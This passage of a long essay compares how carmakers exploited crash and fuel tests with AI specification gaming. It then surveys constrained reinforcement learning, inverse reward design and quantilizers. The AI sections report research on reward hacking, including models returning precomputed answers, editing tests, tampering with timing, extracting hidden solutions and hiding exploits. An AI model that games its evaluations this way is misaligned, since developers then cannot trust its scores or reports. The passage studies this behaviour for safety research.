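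There is also no evidence that anyone weakened the passenger's side. An optimizer that trims a steel bar removes the rust allowance, whereas these manufacturers added protection on the driver's side and left the passenger's side as it was. The passenger was therefore less protected than the driver, though not necessarily less protected than before.

### What happened when the test changed

IIHS announced in June 2016 that it might rate the passenger's side, and it published the first official ratings 16 months later. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports one acceptable and two marginal ratings for the other three. No car had a marginal or poor structure, and the main remaining problem was that airbags protected the passenger's head inconsistently. These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so comparing the two sets of results measures the improvement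 only roughly. Mueller thought some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention. A good or acceptable rating on the passenger's side was also about to become a condition for the institute's highest award.

In 2024 IIHS combined the driver and passenger results into a single small-overlap rating. It had already made other tests harder. The side test introduced in 2021 has 82% more crash energy than the old one. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that of 20 small SUVs with good ratings in the old test, only one earned a good rating in the new one.

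IIHS changed the moderate-overlap test because safety had improved less in the back seat than in the front. Belts and crush zones had made the front seats much safer, but the test had no dummy in the back. NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) reports that the risk of death had become 46% higher in the back than in the front. IIHS put a small dummy behind the driver in 2022 and made the test stricter in 2024.

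IIHS's *News releases* gives the first results for several of these changes, including the latest test, which measures neck injuries when another car hits from behind.

| New or harder test | First results published | First group | Good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars | 2 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 13 midsize cars | 10 |
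| Side impact with more energy | 2021 | 20 small SUVs | 1 |
| Moderate overlap with a rear passenger | 2022 | 15 small SUVs | 2 |
| Whiplash | 2026 | 18 small SUVs | 4 |

In four of the five rounds, fewer than a quarter of the cars did well at first. The exception was the passenger-side test, where manufacturers could reuse what they had learned from the driver-side test.

Some back-seat faults were fairly simple to fix. The Nissan Kicks earned a poor rating in the updated moderate-overlap test in 2025. Potter reports in *Only One Of These Crossovers Passed The IIHS's Updated Crash Test* that Nissan changed the rear seat and the device that limits the belt's force, and that cars built after June 2026 earn a good rating. Among other new models, the Audi Q3 was rated poor and the plug-in Toyota RAV4 marginal. Jalopnik's *2026 Audi Q3 And Toyota RAV4 PHEV Underperform* says the rear lap belt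 in both cars slid up from the dummy's pelvis onto its abdomen, where it could injure the organs. For 2026, a car needs a good rating in this test to win either of the institute's awards.

### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators used a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes while the car's wheels turned rollers. The acceleration was gentle, and the air conditioning stayed off. To set the resistance of the rollers, the manufacturer let a car coast on a track and measured how quickly it slowed down.

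The rules gave the manufacturer ways to lower the official figure at each step. The laboratory could be anywhere from 20 to 30 °C, and a warmer engine wastes less fuel. The manufacturer could run the coasting test with favourable tyres on a smooth track. It could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the measured one. These reductions multiply, so three reductions of 4% lower the result by 11.5% in total. The car then uses 13% more fuel on the road than its official figure, even before counting the effects of traffic and weather.

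The official figure mattered more from 2009, when the European Union adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding them. Many countries also taxed cars by this figure. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared official figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. It found that fuel consumption on the road exceeded the official figure by less than 10% for cars from 2001 and by about 40% for cars from the mid-2010s.

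A growing gap between official and road fuel consumption makes cars seem to improve faster than they do. Suppose a model's official consumption falls from 7 to 5 litres per 100 km, while the gap grows from 10% to 40%. Its road consumption falls from 7.7 to 7 litres, so the driver saves 9% instead of the advertised 29%.

Using the permitted tolerances was lawful, unlike Volkswagen's defeat devices, which US regulators exposed in 2015. Software in the company's diesel cars detected the laboratory test and ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, only during the test. This broke an explicit prohibition and concerned a different pollutant. The fuel gap would have existed even if every manufacturer had obeyed the rules.

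From September 2017 the European Union phased in a new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. It is longer and faster than the old cycle and gives manufacturers less freedom in how they prepare the car. The new test removed most of the gap between test results and real driving, but part of it later came back. ICCT put the gap at about 8% for cars of 2018 and about 14% for cars of 2022.

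New cars in Europe now also record the fuel they use on the road. The European Commission published the first official results in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. This is higher than ICCT's estimate, which relied on consumption reported by German drivers. Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that can be charged from the mains, emitted about 3.5 times the official amount of carbon dioxide. Their official figure depends on an assumed share of driving on battery power, but owners charged them and drove on electricity much less than assumed. The European Union has since decided to lower the assumed share in stages, starting in 2025.

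### How much good the crash tests did

A test that manufacturers design for can still make cars safer. In 2026, IIHS crashed a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer head-on into a 2026 model. IIHS (2026) reports that the old car's passenger compartment was crushed, while the new one's stayed intact and its driver would probably have walked away with bruises.

Death rates show the same pattern. When two similar vehicles collide head-on, a driver's risk of death is 46% lower in a vehicle rated good in the original moderate-overlap test than in one rated poor, according to IIHS (2025). An earlier analysis found 74% lower odds, but with a wide confidence interval (28% to 91%). For the driver-side small-overlap test, IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) gives a reduction of 12%. That figure covers all frontal crashes, most of which are not small-overlap crashes,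 so it doesn't show that the later test worked less well in the crashes it was meant for.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated the total. Let E be the fraction by which a good rating lowers the death rate, G₀ the share of cars with good ratings at the start and G the share in a later year. If F people died in that year, the number of lives saved is

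F × E × (G − G₀)/(1 − E × G)

Suppose a good rating lowers the death rate by 40%, the share of cars with that rating rises from 20% to 90%, and 1,000 people die. The formula gives about 1,440 deaths if the share had stayed at 20%, so the increase saved about 440 lives.

| Test | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 24,920 |
| Side impact | 18,224 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 3,592 |
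| Roof strength | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 185 |

The total is about 48,000. This assumes that the tests caused the whole increase in good ratings, although government standards and ordinary progress would have produced some of it. Schumacher and colleagues separated belted from unbelted occupants, because people in lower-rated cars wear belts less often, and compared only cars with certain safety equipment. They did not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. They work for IIHS, and the paper is a preprint. The true number could be well below 48,000, but only a very large error would reduce the benefit to zero.

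The crash tests probably did more good than the old fuel test because the cheapest way to pass them was usually to build a stronger compartment or a better belt, and these also protect people in real crashes. In the fuel test, a manufacturer could lower its official figure by testing at 29 °C, which saves the owner no fuel.

### Why the tests could be repaired

IIHS keeps its crash tests largely independent of manufacturers. Edmunds' *I Watched the IIHS Crash Test a Mazda CX-5* explains that the institute buys its cars from dealers, though a manufacturer sometimes reimburses it. Under the old European fuel rules, by contrast, the manufacturer prepared the car and paid the company that tested it. To save time, IIHS accepts a manufacturer's own video and measurements for some ratings and runs occasional audit tests to check them.

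IIHS found the small-overlap problem by studying how people were dying in cars with good ratings, and it found the back-seat problem the same way. Independent testing alone would not have revealed the small-overlap problem, because even an honest tester can repeat the wrong test for years. On-board fuel meters similarly measure fuel consumption in ordinary use, which is what regulators care about, so a manufacturer gains little from a car that is economical only in the laboratory.

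IIHS also kept changing its tests. Once nearly every car earns a good rating, a test no longer gives manufacturers a reason to improve, so the institute has usually made it harder or dropped it. Each round exposed a weakness that the previous one had missed. The small-overlap test came 17 years after the moderate-overlap test, and its passenger-side version came five years later. The frontal tests did not include a dummy in the back seat until 27 years after the moderate-overlap test began.

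The problem could be fixed slowly because no single failure was beyond recovery. A manufacturer that received a poor rating lost some sales but could fix its next model. Failures on the road were often fatal, and more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014 alone. But such deaths happened in separate crashes over many years, so investigators could find the pattern in time to improve later cars.

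## AI systems that exploit the slack in a task

Developers often judge AI systems by a score, much as cars are rated by crash tests. For example, a system that writes programs may count as successful if its program passes a set of tests. The tests check only part of what the program should do, so a program can pass without doing its job. Writers on AI risk argued years ago that powerful systems would exploit such gaps, perhaps disastrously. Researchers have since measured how often existing systems do so.

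### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, an article he last edited in 2016, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that for most goals people might formalize or teach to an AI system, the highest-scoring outcome is a strange extreme that nobody intended.

Yudkowsky's main example starts with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. A system could learn this goal from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would instead fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. A given amount of matter yields the most smiles when each is as small as possible. The goal sets no minimum size for a smile, like an optimization problem that sets no minimum thickness for a plate.

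Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ordinary ambiguity. A system that picked at random among the many things "smile" covers might well do no harm. But maximizing the number of smiles systematically favours the smallest ones, which are the least like what Hibbard had in mind.

Yudkowsky also argues that most simple patches fail because they tend to leave another extreme available, though he does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. Suppose an AI system told to fill a cauldron floods the building, because its goal gives a higher score for more water. Its programmers forbid it to move more than 50 kg of material, so it builds other machines to carry the water. They then change the goal so that four buckets earn the full score, but the system can still raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99% by building machines that keep refilling it. If the programmers accept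 any plan with a 99.9% chance of success, flooding the building still qualifies, and some step in the system's search may favour it for another reason.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same pattern over a longer series of patches. An AI system whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the system switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts looking for a new drug. After further penalties, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each time, the system chooses the unpenalized plan most similar to its previous one.

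Exploiting the slack in a task requires a system that searches for plans by their results, and a domain with too many similar plans to list. In tic-tac-toe, a penalty for playing in the centre works because the board has only nine squares. The people writing the penalties must also not have fully defined what they want. Drela's airfoils partly meet these conditions, but a few flight conditions were enough to give a good airfoil over a short range of speeds. It is much harder to penalize every way of making people happy that they would object to.

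### Variables missing from the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is harmful if people care about one of those variables.

Optimization often, but not always, pushes a variable missing from the objective towards an extreme. This tends to happen when changing the variable frees something that can improve the objective. For example, minimizing the weight of a steel bar favours removing its rust allowance, because that saves metal, but gives no reason to change its colour, which does not affect the weight.

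Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this makes people worse off. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and the person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute s_i has a lowest possible value, b_i.

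A machine then changes the world step by step to increase a proxy Ũ, an objective that includes only some of the attributes:

maximize Ũ(the named attributes) subject to C(s) ≤ 0 and s_i ≥ b_i for every i

By their first theorem, if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled. In the opening section's terms, the lower bound on every missing attribute becomes an active constraint.

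Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation website that has four attributes, though two are enough to show the effect. Let a be advertising revenue and q the quality of what users see, with U = a + q and a² + q² ≤ 100. The site starts with a = 6 and q = 8, and the proxy is revenue alone.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
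| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

Moving resources from quality to revenue raises utility at first because revenue has the higher sensitivity, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as the utility gained per unit of resource used on an attribute, (∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i). Here sensitivity is 1/(2s_i), so it starts at 1/12 for revenue and 1/16 for quality. The two sensitivities are equal when both attributes are at 7.07, where utility is highest. After that, each further unit of revenue lowers quality by more than one unit, and the last lowers it by 4.36 units. Revenue keeps rising throughout, so the proxy doesn't show that utility has started to fall.

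The loss stops at a utility of 10, because in this formula negative quality would use up resources just as positive quality does. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. At least one attribute left out of the proxy must also be able to fall far enough. Optimizing the proxy then eventually brings utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the machine uses.

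To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the state with the highest proxy score among all those with a utility of at least u. From there, the machine can still raise the score by reducing an attribute the proxy leaves out and increasing one it includes. The new state scores higher than any state with a utility of at least u, so fully optimizing the proxy must lead to a utility below u.

For example, an optimizer gives no material to a truss bar that the design load does not need. Suppose two bars share 10 units of material and each resists a different load. The compliance under each load is 1 divided by the volume of its bar, and lower compliance is better. With 5 units in each bar, both compliances are 0.2. If the objective includes only the first load, the optimizer moves material to the first bar. At 9.9 and 0.1 units, the compliances are 0.101 and 10. Moving the last 0.1 units reduces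 the first compliance by only 1% but makes the second infinite.

The second theorem's condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If utility were instead a + ½q and the budget a + q ≤ 10, every unit moved from quality to revenue would raise utility by half a unit. A machine that wasted nothing could then maximize revenue without making the person worse off. The theorem also assumes the machine optimizes completely. In the table, a machine that stopped at a revenue of 8 would leave utility where it started.

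### Measurements on coding tasks

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) after seeing many exploits in its own tests. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. METR concentrated on OpenAI's o3 and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

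In one RE-Bench-style task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. METR suggests that exploits were more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

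The true rates may be higher. METR compared two methods of finding reward hacking on runs of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each method missed cases that the other found. Both found the same two cases, but one also found two more, and the other found one more.

METR also added different instructions to a research task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned one in 14 of 20 runs. METR notes that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

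People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. Still, it suggests that those with a reason to exploit a gap in the scoring do not always do so.

It is often hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty by making existing coding tasks impossible. They changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the AI systems to follow the description, so a system could pass the tests only by cheating.

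The tasks were short programming problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench and repairs to larger, multi-file programs from one called SWE-bench. The table gives the cheating rates of GPT-5, another OpenAI model.

| Task | Change to the tests | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problem | One wrong answer | Strict | 2.9% |
| Short problem | Contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |
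| Short problem | Contradictory tests | Loose | 92% |
| Repair | One wrong answer | Strict | 76% |
| Repair | Contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| Repair | Contradictory tests | Loose | 66% |
| Repair | Contradictory tests | Strict, with a way to stop and ask for help | 9% |

The strict instructions required the system to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the short problems, they almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The instructions reduced cheating much less on the repairs. Giving the system a formal way to end the task and ask a person for help reduced o3's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs from 49% to 12%, but it had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic.

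These rates come from impossible tasks, so they do not show how often the same systems cheat when an honest solution exists. In structural optimization, a program can report that a problem has no solution because its constraints contradict each other. Most versions of this experiment had no formal way to report an impossible task, so an honest system failed the tests. Repeated failure may also encourage cheating. Allowing up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory repairs from 33% to 38% across the models tested.

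In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software setup. The Decoder's article *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.

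METR also tried discarding the runs with cheating. According to R&D World, this gave an estimate of 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. The model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, so counting every exploit as a failure can underestimate its ability, while counting every exploit as a success can greatly overestimate it.

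### Permitted slack and broken rules

Some of these exploits stayed within the instructions. Zhong and colleagues told the systems not to modify the tests, but a program can obey that instruction and still recognize the tested inputs and return the expected answers, so that it works only on those inputs. Other systems changed the tests despite the instruction. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, a model from Alibaba, cheated successfully on the contradictory repairs, they changed the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

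A constraint in a structural problem rules out every design that breaks it, but an AI system can disobey an instruction and still get a high score if the scorer checks only the final result. If developers train a system with such a scorer, the instruction, though written down, affects the score no more than the rust allowance affected the optimization of the bar.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether blocking one exploit leads to another. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, systems could still recognize the tested inputs or interfere with the comparison of answers. But read-only tests worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests. If it had always switched to the nearest remaining exploit, blocking those edits would have helped little. In OpenAI research cited by METR, training a model not to exploit a task sometimes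 led it to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. That result fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument better, perhaps because training gives a system many attempts to find an alternative.

### Trained systems and exact optimizers

Unlike a truss program, which searches for the best design each time it runs, a language model does not necessarily search for the highest score on each task. METR points out that its tests give the model no reward, so the cheating is more likely to be a habit learned in training, where developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In one group of runs that supports this explanation, o3 was given a programming task and often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. This could not have raised its score, but it might have worked on similar tasks in training.

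An exact optimizer would also exploit a gap in the scoring whenever this gave the highest score. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of HCAST runs, which is too few to fit that description even if it missed several times as many. The runs in which o3 always cheated fit it better. In today's systems, training on a score can therefore produce exploitation, but the frequency depends heavily on the task, the instructions and the model. The theorem about proxies assumes complete optimization, so it does not predict these rates.

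Sceptics of edge instantiation object to the kind of system it assumes. In the comments on Arbital's article, a researcher addressed as Paul argued that reasonable developers would not build a system to maximize an explicit goal with a list of exceptions, because this was obviously unworkable. If people cannot define what they want, he wrote, they need a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. The reply was that other designs would probably still, at some stage, maximize something over a large range of options.

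The way developers train language models partly supports both positions. No one gives the models a complete written goal, and developers also train them to follow instructions and respect users' intentions. But training on automatically scored tasks does use an explicit objective, and METR thinks its tests resemble that training more than the training to follow instructions.

The evidence suggests that a system can understand what people meant and still exploit a task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to exploit a scorer matched the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On some other tasks, it consistently judged its exploits acceptable. The objection that a capable system would understand people's intentions does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, because he assumes that a system can understand what people want and still pursue a different goal.

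The exploits METR found in 2025 were fairly harmless and easy to notice, and far less serious than covering the universe in smiley faces. Yudkowsky expects the problem to be much less severe in weaker systems, where patches may appear to work. So success with today's systems would not refute his claim about more powerful ones, but that claim is also hard to test before such systems exist.

Edge instantiation is also less convincing for modest goals. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* compares an AI system that makes as many widgets as possible with one that aims for exactly 15. The first could always gain from controlling more of the world's resources, while the second might reach its target by running an ordinary factory efficiently. However, if w is the number of widgets and the score is −(w − 15)², the expected score is

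−var(w) − (E(w) − 15)²

Here E(w) is the average output and var(w) is its variance. Even when the average is exactly 15, the system can improve its score by making output more predictable. It might do this by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who could interfere. Although the target for average output is not extreme, the best possible variance is zero, which is an extreme value.

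The possible gain is limited, however. If output averages 15 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected score is −1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the score to −0.01, and further control can add at most another 0.01. If the objective includes even a small penalty for extra control, the system may do best by stopping there. A system that maximizes output without limit has no comparable cap on its gains.

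## Whether safety margins can be built into an AI's objective

Engineers keep an optimizer from using up the safety margin by tightening a limit, designing for a range of conditions, or stopping the search before it reaches an extreme. AI researchers have proposed a counterpart to each. Some of these add margin only for quantities that someone has specified, while others also preserve part of what the objective leaves out.

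### Tighter limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second number that counts undesirable events such as entering a hazardous area. For a policy π, let J_R(π) be the average reward in an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, and J_C(π) the average cost. The problem is then:

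maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit d is the cost budget. A common training method maximizes J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), raising λ while the cost is above the budget and lowering it while the cost is below. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier from the opening section. Here it is the penalty per unit of cost, and the method has to find its value by trial and error.

In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget for safety cost, the best permitted policy uses the whole budget, so it has no margin either. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 20, and the best unrestricted policy earns 18 at a cost of 60. With a budget of 25, a system could follow the second policy in one episode out of eight and the first in the rest, for an average cost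 of 25 and an average reward of 11. The same mixing improves any policy that leaves budget unused. Fan and colleagues regard unused budget as reward that a system could often recover, and their training method raises the cost when it is below the budget.

In practice, policies end up on both sides of the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared twelve methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Late in training, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method of the kind just described, averaged costs between 22.0 and 30.5 and exceeded the limit on four tasks. Belouadah and colleagues explain that λ reacts with a delay, so the cost can swing back and forth across the limit.

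The average also hides bad episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They therefore measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On one navigation task, a policy with an average cost of 20 averaged 204 in its worst tenth.

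The size of violations matters as well as their number. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method exceeded its budget in 36% of episodes with a simulated walking robot, and another did so in 18%. The second method's violations were about twice as large, so both methods went over by about 2.2 on average across all episodes.

### What a buffer achieves

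The direct counterpart of a safety factor is to train an AI with a lower limit than the one it must meet. Tetteh and Fleming tried this with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They counted the time steps each robot spent above a speed limit, and the limit on that count was 25 in every case.

| Robot | Limit used in training | Reward | Average cost in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
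| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,255 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1,693 | Within 25 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Hopper | 5 | 1,000 | Within 25 |

The rows without a buffer average three training runs and the others are single runs, so the comparison is rough. Without a buffer, one HalfCheetah policy exceeded ten times its budget in 85 of 200 episodes. The buffer prevented this, but the buffered policy earned 41% less than Tetteh and Fleming's own method, which penalizes the highest predicted costs. That method earned 2,868 with HalfCheetah and had no cost in the worst tenth.

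Other buffers failed. When Tetteh and Fleming used a second training method, none of the limits they tried kept HalfCheetah's worst episodes within the budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that lowering the limit from 25 to 15 on a task called FormulaOne reduced the final cost only from 40.7 to 33.8. The lower limit was tested in one run, which also differed slightly in its other settings.

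Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraints on a navigation task with dense hazards, and none worked. As the penalty on cost grew, the robot earned almost no reward, but the cost in the worst tenth of its episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task. An engineer can usually make a steel bar safer by adding metal, but a tighter limit helps a robot only if some policy is both safe and useful and training can find it.

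A buffer also needs an accurate estimate of the cost, much as the aircraft factor needs an accurate limit load. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a key reason why systems break their limits during training. If a system's estimates are 40% too low, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 leaves no margin, because an estimated cost of 15 means a true cost of 25. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a tightened limit, and states that it reduces risk only if the cost estimates rank actions correctly.

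Researchers have varied the size and shape of the margin. The analysis in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) confirms that a larger margin reduces both violations and reward. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that starts before the limit and grows, because training is often unstable near the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero, on the grounds that any higher limit explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour. Since the cost can't be negative, an average of zero means that practically every episode has zero cost, which also removes the tail of high-cost episodes. A zero limit may be unachievable on the dense-hazard tasks, where no method that Tetteh and Fleming tested kept the cost of its worst episodes within even 25.

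### A harm limit for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, put a buffer into the training of language models. They used people's comparisons of pairs of responses to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The language model then learned to be as helpful as possible subject to

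average harm score + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. The added term allows for the error in estimating an average from a sample, so K shrinks as the sample grows. It does not limit the harm of the worst responses.

After training, Chittepu and colleagues test the model on prompts they held back. It passes only if they can be confident, at a chosen level, that its true average harm score is within the limit. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the test uses 4,000 responses, the measured average must be at least 0.2 below the limit for 90% confidence. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer may go back to an earlier one.

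In one experiment with five limits, from 0 down to −12, and a single trial for each, the buffered method met all five limits, while an earlier method without the buffer missed the two strictest. In another experiment, the buffered method produced no unsafe model in 30 trials. That supports a failure rate below about 10%, which is the rate the method guarantees.

The guarantee applies to the harm score and assumes that users' prompts will resemble those in the test. If the scoring model fails to detect some kind of harm, a stricter limit on the score may not reduce that harm.

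### A set of possible rewards

Robust design suggests a way to deal with a reward that may be wrong. People can give the system a set 𝓡 of rewards that they might have meant, and ask for the policy with the best worst case:

maximize over policies π: the smallest J_r(π) over all r in 𝓡

Suppose a delivery robot's written reward penalizes driving on gravel but not on wet concrete, because there was no wet concrete where the designer tested the robot. Crossing wet concrete would save time worth 10 points, so a robot following the written reward crosses. If the robot instead plans for the worst case across a set of possible rewards, with penalties of 0, 5 and 100 points for crossing, the worst case is a net loss of 90 points, so it goes around.

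*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, obtains this kind of uncertainty by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

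The last factor is the prior, the probability of each possible reward before the system sees the written one. A reward that wrongly ignored gravel would make the robot behave badly at the test site, so the penalty the designer wrote for gravel is informative. The site had no wet concrete, so any penalty for it would have led to the same behaviour there. The written reward is therefore almost no evidence about concrete, and the range of possible penalties stays as wide as in the prior. The robot plans to avoid places where the reward is this uncertain.

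If a designer had no reason to consider something, inverse reward design treats its omission from the objective as a lack of evidence about what the designer wants, unlike the optimizer that removed the steel bar's rust allowance. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in experiments. The survey also describes a procedure in which the system asks the user about the situations it is most unsure of.

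The method depends on its assumptions about the designer and the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the earlier paper, assumes that the designer's reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment, but a careless designer may choose a reward that doesn't.

The true reward may also lie outside the set. If the set contains only penalties of 0 and 5 for wet concrete and the true penalty is 100, every reward in the set favours crossing. The robot crosses with no sign of doubt in its calculation. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about incomplete objectives also applies. If every reward in the set omits something people care about, the worst-case reward omits it too, and an optimizer can still drive the omitted thing to its lowest value.

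A larger set makes this less likely but can make the robot useless. If the set includes a heavy penalty for every unfamiliar surface, the robot may never leave the depot. As with the trusses, someone has to decide which possibilities are worth protecting against.

### Good enough instead of best

As the cauldron example showed, a system that maximizes its expected score keeps gaining by making success more probable. Similarly, if an engineer asked for the steel bar least likely to fail, with no limit on weight, the optimizer could always add more steel. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, so it seems to have no reason to go to extremes.

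Reliability-based design avoids this because it minimizes cost and so stops at the permitted probability of failure. An AI system could likewise minimize effort or side effects subject to a 99.9% chance of success. It would then have no reason to aim for 99.99%. However, it would reduce these at the expense of anything its objective left out. Its plan would also tend to have exactly the required probability of success, with no margin for a mistake in the calculation. Such a mistake can matter a lot, as in the steel bar example.

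A system could instead be a satisficer, which accepts the first good enough plan it finds without minimizing anything. That plan could still involve flooding the building, depending on the order in which the search produces plans. Yudkowsky also points out that a satisficer might build a second system that maximizes, since doing so could also be a good enough plan.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) address this by specifying where the plans come from. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution p(a), such as the actions a careful person might take, with their probabilities. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones whose probabilities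 add up to q. It then picks one at random, in proportion to p(a).

Let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative, and let H = Σ p(a)h(a) be the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The actions that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely. The expected harm is therefore

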